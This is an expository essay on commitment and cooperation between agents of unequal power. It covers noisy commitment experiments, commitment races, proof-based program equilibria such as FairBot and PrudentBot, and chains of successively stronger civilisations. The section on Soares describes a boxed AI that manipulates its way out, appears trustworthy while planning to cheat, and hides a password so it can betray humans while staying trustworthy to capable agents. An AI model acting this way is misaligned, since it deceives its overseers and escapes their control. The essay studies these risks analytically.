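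Theory allows both outcomes, and the dispute is over which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the mixed one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, give some support from a broader class of games. They find that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game always has close counterparts in the noisy game when the noise is small.

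Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, put the question to economics students in Berlin. In their game, successful commitment raised the first mover's payoff from 3.20 to 4.80 and cut the second mover's from 4.80 to 2.40. Each of the three main groups had 20 first movers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. These are the numbers who chose the committing move:

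| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Bagwell's prediction that a little noise makes commitment worthless looks plausible in the first round with 10% noise, but the students then learned to commit. Huck and Müller suspect that the group with perfect signals got bored, which would explain why it ended up committing less often than the group with 1% noise. The groups are small, but the results are hard to reconcile with Bagwell's prediction.

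### Handing the decision to someone else

A weaker party that can't trust itself to carry out a threat might appoint somebody else to do it. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give the example of an ultimatum. Player 1 can make a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing, so player 1 makes it.

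Suppose player 2 hires an agent whose contract pays only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes the high offer. But Michael Katz showed in 1991 that unobservable contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. So it seems that the stronger party can ignore the weaker party's instructions if it can't see them.

Koçkesen and Ok let player 1 see whether player 2 has hired an agent, though player 1 still can't read the contract. In one equilibrium, player 2 hires no one, because if player 2 did, player 1 would think there was at least a one-in-five chance that the agent would accept anything, and would make the low offer. In another, player 2 hires an agent who is probably tough, and player 1 makes the high offer.

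They find the second more reasonable. Player 2 has no reason to pay an agent to do what player 2 would have done for free, so hiring one suggests that the agent is tough. The argument holds only if the agent costs less than the $4 at stake and player 2 can't secretly rewrite the contract later.

So the weaker party with a harvest might deter a stronger one by making a visible sacrifice, such as giving up control of the seed store, even if the stronger party can't inspect the new arrangement. A simple mechanism would be better still. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, observes that automatic devices can be transparent because they are separate from the complicated agent that set them up.

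### Refusing to look

If reading the weaker party's decision procedure can cost the stronger party money, the stronger party can respond by not reading it. This works in the commitment game, provided the weaker party knows about it. If the stronger party can show that it will never look, the weaker party no longer has a reason to choose R and goes back to L.

Even a small observation cost can have the same effect. As in the trust game, the follower has no reason to pay to check a commitment that is sure to be kept, and the leader won't keep a commitment that nobody checks. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small observation cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all.

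The commitment game with a reading cost of 0.2 shows that this doesn't hold everywhere. The same economists found earlier, in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (2007), that commitment loses all its value in contests where the follower pays to see the leader's effort, but keeps its value in tournaments where the follower pays to see how effective that effort was. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise an observation to buy, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

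Refusing to look helps the stronger party much less against the harvest policy, because the weaker party stops planting after a seizure whether or not the stronger party knew it would. A stronger party that stays ignorant and seizes the harvest gets 3, and nothing is planted afterward.

The stronger party's refusal to read the weaker party's policy can help it only if the weaker party hasn't settled on one yet. Striking hurts the weaker party too, so it may not adopt a policy of striking if it knows the policy will go unread. The stronger party therefore wants to show that it won't read the policy before the weaker party commits, and the weaker party wants to commit before that happens.

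### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. So when two of them interact, each has a reason to commit before the other does.

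The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has done the same. A player in this kind of game benefits from being read. Kovařík and colleagues note that if somebody pays one player to read the other, the equilibrium that favours the reader disappears.

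Agents risk committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are respectable mathematical accounts of fair division, but they sometimes disagree, and the two systems end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

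Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may fail to see this coming, because the pressure to be early makes them commit before they are as clever as they will later become. He also suspects that threats may be more common among AI systems than among people, since a system that can edit its own code can easily make terrible commitments. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

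### Does the first to commit win?

Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what an agent has learned when it fixes its policy, not to clock time. An agent that already knows the other's commitment adapts to it and gets the worse deal.

Some people argue that the weaker party doesn't need to commit early, as long as its decision procedure responds to threats the same way whenever they arrive. Suppose the stronger party announces that it will seize everything unless it gets 3.7 out of every 4. Even if the weaker party has never considered the matter, its decision procedure already determines how it would respond. If it would refuse, a stronger party that can read the procedure has no more reason to threaten it than a blackmailer has to target someone who never pays.

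The stronger party can likewise adopt a procedure that makes its demand regardless of what it reads in the weaker party's code. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay from August 2023, makes this its central objection to several proposed solutions. A policy of refusing threats deters only an opponent whose behaviour depends on that policy, and nobody can be sure of meeting such an opponent.

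The essay applies the point to *updateless* agents, which follow the policy that would have looked best before they received their current information. Such agents can avoid careless commitments because they can still use any information that wouldn't have weakened their bargaining position. But knowing the other side's demand would weaken it. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken as if neither could see the other.

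A popular proposal is to make a fair demand and to reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. The essay argues that this solves the problem only if nearly everyone follows it and agrees on what is fair, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. The second condition is hard to rely on when the fair agent itself refuses to respond to the other side's demands for fear of exploitation.

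Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a way for two agents to avoid fighting when one rejects the other's demand. Each side would offer a series of outcomes that are a little worse for the other side and worse still for itself, until their offers meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. But an aggressive agent might refuse to take part. It may expect a cautious opponent to back down to avoid a fight, and fear that the opponent would ask for more if there were no risk of one.

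*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, proposed a simpler defence, which is to make your own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster, but he no longer thought it was easy to resist the other side's influence.

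Committing first wins only if the other side is still willing to adapt. A stronger party that inspects before acting, and then does whatever serves its interests best, is willing to adapt. A weaker party may be too limited to model the stronger one, so its policy can't depend on what the stronger one has decided. In that case, its simplicity makes it the first to commit, even if it came into existence much later.

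The weaker party could still demand too much. With a discount factor of 0.9, a stronger party that accepts 0.3 a season gets a total value of 3, the same as it would get by seizing one harvest. It loses nothing by refusing those terms, and might refuse just to discourage other weaker parties from making similar demands. If the weaker party offers half, accepting is worth 20 and refusing is worth 3, so the stronger party would have to give up 17 to discourage such demands. The 2023 essay likewise predicts that aggressive demands will be uncommon, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

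## Agents that prove things about each other, and unequal reasoning power

The harvest policy works because the weaker party moves second and can react to what the stronger party did. If both act only once and at the same time, the weaker party can protect itself only by making its action depend on what it reads in the stronger party's decision procedure. The stronger party may also be basing its action on what it reads in the weaker party's procedure.

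To allow for this, we change the running example so that both parties choose whether to cooperate or defect. For the stronger party, cooperating means sparing the weaker one. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

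### Programs that read programs

In a program game, players submit programs that read each other before cooperating or defecting. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

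Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomises is also a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and criticises it as brittle. If someone rewrites one copy in another programming language, or adds a comment to it, the two defect against each other. CliqueBot also suits unequal players badly. Comparing two texts takes hardly any reasoning, so a weak player can run CliqueBot as well as a strong one can. But to cooperate, the strong player has to submit the weak player's program character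 for character and give up whatever its own reasoning could have added.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 fix is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and both always cooperate because the innermost simulation cooperates and every level above it copies that move. But a program that always defects will exploit Oesterheld's program 5% of the time.

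### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whether to cooperate with another program. Their *FairBot* cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because numbers can encode programs. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates without a proof that the other program will too.

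When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This may be surprising, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about a version of this case, and around 95% predicted defection.

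Write □P for "there is a proof of P", and ⊢ P for "the system proves P". Löb's theorem states:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Löb's theorem therefore means that the system can prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. If the system proved that the hypothesis is true if provable, it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

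The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that Ψ is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, then P is true. That is what Ψ means, so the system has proved Ψ, and P follows.

To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

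1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B.
2. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, both FairBots cooperate. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano Arithmetic can carry out all of this reasoning, because it depends only on the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

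Both FairBots therefore have the proof they need, so both cooperate. The argument uses only the rule each program follows, so it still works if the programs are written in different languages or even use somewhat different axioms.

Critch points out that this outcome is awkward for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so it may seem that either program would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can ever defect while FairBot cooperates with it, because FairBot doesn't cooperate with programs that defect against it. As in Newcomb's problem, the dispute matters less if the agent can prepare, because a follower of causal decision theory who can choose which program to submit against a FairBot has a good reason to submit a FairBot too.

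### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch gives it a budget, so that it checks only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. In its simplest form, his bounded version of Löb's theorem states:

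if ⊢ □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then ⊢ p(k) for all k above some threshold.

If p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with budget k cooperate, the condition holds for the same reason as before. The proof of cooperation also fits within the budget once k is large enough, because a single general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number down. The length of the proof therefore grows with the number of digits in k, while the budget grows with k.

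Critch proves that two programs of this kind cooperate whenever both budgets exceed a certain threshold, even if one is vastly larger than the other, so a gap in reasoning power doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. However, his theorem requires each program to search for longer when the other program's text is longer, which is harder for the weaker program if the stronger one is complicated.

### Who gets exploited

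FairBot cooperates with *CooperateBot*, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since FairBot could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Their *PrudentBot* cooperates only if it finds proofs that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the other program would defect against *DefectBot*, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot exploits it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it.

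The second check needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

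PrudentBot has to check how the other program treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program decides by proofs of this kind and checks only how it will be treated itself, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. But the third party in PrudentBot's check is a defector, and a program passes by defecting against it, so the check doesn't test whether the program is kind to the weak.

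Barasz and colleagues use a facetious example to address whether it is wrong to exploit CooperateBot. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The two are technically in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is cooperating, yet nobody would infect their friends to reciprocate. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since the host might then negotiate with it. On this view, a weak agent gets better treatment only if its behaviour depends on how the strong agent will treat it.

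A trusting agent can be exploited even if its trust has limits. Critch, Dennis and Russell compare two programs with proof budgets. *DupocBot*, a version of FairBot with a budget, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. *CupodBot* cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only against programs it has proved will defect. But two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, because the argument that makes FairBots cooperate also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

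Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, for their own proof system. Critch and colleagues had earlier pointed out that the natural argument, from symmetry, might fail. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, but the swap doesn't extend to the program's proof checker, which might treat the two words differently.

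Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, but not which is which. If someone swaps the two actions everywhere in a valid proof, the result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length. So whenever a program's proof search succeeds, the swapped program's search succeeds too, and the swapped program takes the opposite action. Since DupocBot and CupodBot are swapped versions of each other, they must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

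DupocBot therefore gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever budget they share. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof short enough to find, so DupocBot defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default.

Unconditional cooperators can still do well in some populations. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, and in further simulations cooperation also increased as the programs could see more of each other. DupocBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program, and CooperateBot was safe because the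 programs that exploited it had died out. PrudentBot wasn't among the eight, and Critch and colleagues think that programs like it could eliminate CooperateBots.

### When one side can't find the proof

An agent whose proof budget is too small to find the proof it needs takes its default action, so its outcome depends on that default. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot that can check proofs of up to 10 characters. It can't prove even that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates by default and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

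A DupocBot with a tiny budget is safe from exploitation, but it defects against everyone, including much more capable DupocBots that would have cooperated with it. Against those DupocBots, each side gets 1 instead of 2. The stronger party loses as much as the weaker one, so it has a reason to be easy to understand. In Critch and colleagues' terms, DupocBot rewards *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation that it can verify within its budget. A cooperator whose code is too tangled to verify gets nothing from it.

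Cooperation is especially hard to verify when a program will cooperate because its search for a reason to defect will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that a system can't always prove within k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols has failed. For example, a program might search for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects. A proof of that failure within k symbols would in effect prove that the program defects, so the search would have found it and succeeded.

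This limits what PrudentBot can do in practice. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a proof budget, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs of failure have to be. So we don't yet know whether PrudentBot can be both prudent and cooperative when computing power is limited.

### When more computing power hurts

The result for DupocBot and CupodBot assumes equal budgets. If DupocBot's budget were exponentially larger, it could check every proof CupodBot might find, confirm that CupodBot's search would fail, and so prove that CupodBot would cooperate. CupodBot couldn't prove that DupocBot's much larger search would fail, because that proof would be far too long for CupodBot's budget. Both would cooperate, and DupocBot would get 2 instead of the 3 it would get with equal budgets.

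More computing power can also hurt an agent in a variant of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor is much weaker than the agent. It can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can prove simple facts about the program, and it puts $1 million in the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it knows whether the box is full before it chooses, and it reasons that taking both boxes will get it $1,000 more.

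The agent would reason this way whether it found the box full or empty, and the predictor can work that out without simulating the agent. So the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler agent that always takes only one box would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily prove that it would do so.

The same thing can happen to a stronger party facing a weak FairBot. Suppose the stronger party simulates FairBot and then chooses the action with the higher payoff. That action is always defection, so FairBot can't prove that the stronger party will cooperate. Both defect, and each gets 1. The stronger party would have got 2 by submitting a FairBot of its own.

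The stronger party loses here because it chooses its best response after simulating the weaker party. It could avoid the loss by settling on a policy before it runs the simulation. But it would then have to keep to that policy even after learning that the weaker party will cooperate, and give up the extra 1 it could get by defecting. Functional and causal decision theory disagree about whether it should keep to the policy, as they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

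### Half-understanding a stronger agent

The weak FairBot has some power over the stronger party because it cooperates only if it can prove that the stronger party will. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) centrally argues that humans might not be able to do anything similar with a superintelligent AI. He is replying to the hope that an AI using functional decision theory, or something like it, would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In his view, such an AI cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants, so it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

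Soares's main example is an AI that values only paperclips and is locked in a box. A human holds the key and offers to let it out in exchange for half the universe. Soares thinks that in reality the AI would manipulate its way out, but he sets that aside. The human studies the AI's code, understands some of it, and guesses there is a 50% chance the AI will keep its side of the bargain. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for someone else's AI to escape, so the human opens the box.

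Soares objects that the human would have opened the box for a traitor too. Let h be the probability that the human releases an AI that would keep the bargain, and t the probability that the human releases one that would break it. If the whole universe is worth 1 to the AI, an honest AI expects h/2 and a traitor expects t. Honesty is the better choice only if h is more than twice t. When the human can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, h equals t, and a traitor expects twice as much as an honest AI. The human's 50% guess doesn't affect this comparison, however well calibrated it is.

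The human could make honesty more attractive to the AI by asking for less. If the human asks for a share s of the universe, the AI does better by being honest when h(1 − s) is greater than t. For a share of 1%, the human needs to be only slightly more likely to release an honest AI than a traitor. Soares notes that, in Newcomb's problem, a predictor needs to be right only a little more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxing to earn more on average.

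But the AI can influence these probabilities. Soares agrees that an honest AI has a strong incentive to be legible, but thinks an AI has an even stronger incentive to *seem* legible while planning to cheat. If a traitor can imitate every sign of honesty that the human can check, t rises to equal h, and the AI does no better by being honest than by cheating, however little the human asks for.

The AI might be able to cheat humans while staying trustworthy to more capable agents. Soares imagines that it hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't understand, then cooperates only with agents that understand it well enough to find the password and betrays the rest. An agent as capable as the AI would see this and might still be willing to deal with it.

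Soares does allow one case in which such an AI would spare a "cooperate-rock", an agent that cooperates unconditionally. Suppose that 10% of the agents it expects to meet are cooperate-rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used here, an AI that spares rocks gets 2 every time, while one that exploits them gets 3 from the rocks and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. Sparing the rocks pays more as long as they make up less than half of the agents the AI meets.

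He doubts that the universe is like this. He also argues that agents should count in proportion to what they have to offer, and that the AI would give up a great deal by not exploiting humans who control half of its corner of the universe.

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, suggested that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hopes that Soares was criticising. About 15 years earlier, he and Yudkowsky had argued about a game in which some rounds are public and some are private, and only the smart players can work out in advance which are which. Dai concluded that smart players should defect in private rounds. Yudkowsky replied that less smart players would foresee this even without knowing which rounds were private, so smart players would do better to be the kind of player that cooperates. Dai thought this reply implied that humans should be able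 to cooperate with a superintelligence in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yudkowsky doubted he had ever called such agents friendly. He thought they would coordinate well with each other, but not with humans. His less smart players could simulate the smart players faithfully, except that they couldn't predict which rounds would be private. He said he hadn't had humans in mind, but Dai pointed out that the old discussion had used Dai himself as an example. Another commenter argued that humanity is now in the position of the unconditional cooperator, because it can't make its decision to build an AI depend on what that AI would do. Nobody in the exchange claimed that humans can already predict a superintelligence well enough to bargain with it.

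The strongest reason to think a weaker party can protect itself is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues observe that if two DupocBots first check a ready-made proof that they will cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. A stronger party that wants the weaker one's cooperation could therefore submit a short program with a proof that the program will cooperate, and the weaker party would only have to check the proof. If the weaker party refuses to deal without such a proof, a stronger party that plans to defect can't succeed by making its program hard to understand.

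This proposal avoids Soares's 50% guess, but it requires the stronger party to hand its decision to a program simple enough for the weaker party to check. An AI made of weights that nobody understands can't offer such a proof about itself. It could write a short program to act for it, but the weaker party would need to know that the AI couldn't overrule the program later. Soares adds that people who could verify an AI's conduct this thoroughly wouldn't need a bargain, because they could build an AI that treated them well unconditionally. That may be a good reason not to rely on bargaining, but it doesn't help a weaker party that has no say in how the stronger one is built.

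## Being judged by a later and stronger agent

A weaker party that has nothing to withhold, and can't verify what the stronger party shows it, cannot protect itself. Any restraint on the stronger party then has to come from someone stronger still. A chain of civilisations illustrates the argument that it could. B discovers A, which is much weaker. Later C, stronger than B, discovers B, then D discovers C, and so on. At each meeting the newcomer either spares or exploits the civilisation it has found, with the payoffs of the running example. All but the strongest would do better if every newcomer spared the civilisation it found.

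Under the proposed rule, each civilisation should treat a weaker one at least as well as the weaker one treated those below it. Suppose C is stronger than B, and B is stronger than A. A has never had power over anyone, so B should spare it. If B exploits A, C is free to exploit B. B therefore has a selfish reason to spare A, even though A can do nothing to B.

An early argument of this kind appeared in 2017 in *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, an essay that tries to give a newly built superintelligence a reason to be benevolent. The weak form of the "theorem" is that an older, benevolent superintelligence might already control the universe, and the strong form is that one probably does. The essay argues that the new superintelligence could not succeed against the older one, so it should adopt compatible goals. It infers that the older one is benevolent from the fact that it has let humans exist.

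Readers pointed out that, by this argument, if the older superintelligence must approve of whatever it has allowed, it must also approve of human misery, so the new one should not relieve that misery, just as it should not kill the humans. The author replied that human life has been improving, which suggests the direction the older superintelligence favours. Another reader objected that the older superintelligence might take billions of years to intervene. A new one that wanted to cause suffering could cause so much in the meantime that no later punishment would outweigh it.

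In that essay the stronger agent protects humans because it has some use for them. The chain argument requires a weaker assumption: C can be indifferent to A as long as C's treatment of B depends on what B did to A. The same author's *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution*, from January 2024, comes closer to this with "superrational signalling". It argues that a distant and powerful agent will eventually receive light from Earth and see how a new AI treated humans. The agent will take this as a sign of whether the AI generally cooperates, and may retaliate on behalf of victims who can't.

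The sign is weak evidence of future behaviour, though, because an AI that exploits only those who can't retaliate would still behave well towards an agent that can. Under the chain rule, C makes its treatment of B depend on B's past, without using that past to predict anything.

### How likely the successor has to be

Let p be B's probability that a successor will arrive, and suppose that any successor will follow the rule. If B spares A, it gets 2 now and another 2 if a successor arrives, or 2 + 2p on average. If B exploits A, it gets 3 now and nothing later. Sparing A is at least as good for B as exploiting it when p is 1/2 or more.

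If B also applies a discount factor δ to later payoffs, δp has to be at least 1/2, so when δ is below 1/2, even a successor that is certain to arrive can't restrain B.

Real successors might misjudge B, or follow some other rule. Let g be what B gains by exploiting A, and L what B loses if a successor exploits it. Let q be the probability that an arriving successor exploits a B that exploited, and e the probability that it exploits a B that spared. Exploiting A then gains B g now but raises its expected loss later from peL to pqL, so B does at least as well by sparing if

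p(q − e)L ≥ g.

In the running example, g is 1 and L is 2. A successor that always tells the two kinds of B apart has q = 1 and e = 0, which gives the earlier condition. If the successor misclassifies each kind one time in ten, q − e is 0.8 and p must be at least 0.625. If q − e is below 1/2, the successor cannot deter B even if it is certain to arrive.

A successor that exploits everybody gives B no reason to behave well, because q and e are both 1, and a successor that spares everybody gives B no reason either. Suppose a fraction f of possible successors follow the rule and the others either exploit everybody or spare everybody, in any proportion. Then q − e equals f, and the condition becomes pfL ≥ g. If a successor is certain to arrive, at least half of the possible successors have to follow the rule.

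The argument looks much stronger if B has much to lose and little to gain. Suppose a successor might destroy B, while A occupies one small planet that B could easily do without. If L is 1,000 times g, then pf only needs to be 0.001. Much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like this.

### Punishing an exploiter

Defenders of the chain rule have claimed that it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the rule as it stands fails once someone has broken it.

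Suppose B has exploited A, and C now arrives. The rule allows C to exploit B, but if C does, D will later see that it did. So C gets 3 by exploiting B and 2 + 2p by sparing it. If p is above 1/2, C does better to spare B, and B goes unpunished. B can foresee this, so it expects 3 + 2p from exploiting A, compared with 2 + 2p from sparing it.

If p is below 1/2, C would carry out the punishment, but the threat is too weak to deter B. The rule works only when p is exactly 1/2.

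The rule has to specify when exploitation is excusable. Even if it only permits D to exploit C, and D might choose not to, C has to guess what D will do, and the rule gives C no basis for the guess.

### Good standing

The repair is to judge agents by their *standing*. A is in good standing because it has never had anyone in its power. Any later agent is in good standing if it spared the agent below it, or if that agent was in bad standing. Each agent then spares a weaker party in good standing and exploits one in bad standing. If everyone else follows this rule, an agent's expected payoffs are:

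| The weaker party's standing | Spare it | Exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 + 2p | 3 |
| Bad | 2 + 2p | 3 + 2p |

In the first row, sparing is best if p is at least 1/2. In the second, exploiting is better by 1 for every p, because it doesn't damage the agent's own standing. The table applies after any history, however many agents have already broken the rule. So the good-standing rule is subgame-perfect whenever p is at least 1/2.

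C gains by punishing an exploiter, so it needs no commitment to do so. It does need a commitment to spare a B that deserves it, because sparing B means giving up that gain. C keeps this commitment only because D will judge C, and D will judge fairly only because E will judge D.

This gives stronger parties a motive to find fault. An agent gets 1 more when the weaker party it meets is in bad standing, so it benefits if its victim is guilty, or at least looks guilty to the next successor. The rule also protects only those who have behaved well. If the way humans treat animals counts as exploitation, a superintelligence could exploit humans without losing its good standing. The chain argument doesn't settle which creatures count as agents.

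An agent's standing is harder to observe than its conduct. If D sees that C exploited B, D also has to know what B did to A before it can judge C. Suppose each agent in a long run exploited the one below it. The first is in bad standing. The second exploited an offender, so it is in good standing. The third exploited an agent in good standing, so it is in bad standing, and standing keeps alternating from there. D has to count back to the last agent that spared someone. If D's record doesn't reach that far, D can't tell whether C committed an offence or punished one.

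A readable decision procedure can fill this gap. If D inspects C and finds that C runs the good-standing rule, D knows that C exploited B because C judged B to be in bad standing. D doesn't have to reconstruct B's history, but it does have to trust C's judgement and be confident that C hasn't changed its procedure since. D can also judge C when C has no record.

Inspection makes the definition circular, because a procedure is acceptable only if it spares agents whose own procedures are acceptable. D could start with a simple case by checking what C's procedure would do to an agent like A, much as PrudentBot checks how another program treats DefectBot. This test isn't enough on its own, because C might spare helpless agents like A and still exploit a B whose procedure is acceptable.

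If D judges C's procedure rather than its act, C also faces a version of Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist in C's position will exploit B if it has not chosen its procedure in advance. If it can choose its procedure before anyone reads it, it will choose the good-standing rule, provided p is above 1/2 and it expects to meet an agent in good standing.

### A chain with a known end

Suppose everyone knows that E is the strongest agent there will ever be. E has no successor to worry about, so it exploits D whatever D has done. D knows this, so it gains nothing by sparing C and exploits C. C can work this out, so it exploits B, and B exploits A for the same reason. A single agent with no successor therefore removes everyone's reason for restraint.

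Game theorists call this pattern the *chainstore paradox*, after a shop that faces a series of would-be competitors. The shop won't fight the last competitor, so by the same backward reasoning it won't fight any, even though fighting early ones to scare off later ones seems sensible. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes this as "the perverse unimportance of repetition".

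The chain doesn't have to be endless to avoid this. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a successor will arrive. The chain will almost certainly end, after nine more agents on average, but nobody knows in advance which agent will be last. Since 0.9 is above 1/2, every agent spares those in good standing.

A sceptic might reply that the last agent could discover that it is the last, and that every agent below it can foresee this. This resembles the unexpected hanging paradox, in which a prisoner is told that he will be hanged on a day he doesn't expect and rules out every day in turn, starting with the last.

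In the chain, the other agents can still follow the rule even if the last agent always finds out that it is last and exploits whoever is below it. Each of them knows that a successor will come, and thinks there is a probability p that this successor will have a successor of its own, in which case the successor follows the rule. Sparing still yields 2 + 2p and exploiting still yields 3, so the threshold for p is still 1/2. This holds even if everyone knows that the last agent will exploit, as long as nobody below knows which agent that is.

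The chain of deterrence fails if everyone knows that a particular agent will think a stronger successor unlikely. That agent will exploit weaker ones, so the agent just below it has no reason to behave well, and the same then holds for each weaker agent in turn. If physics limits how powerful an agent can become, agents near the limit may know that they have reached it, and weaker agents may be able to work out where it is.

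### When everyone expects exploitation

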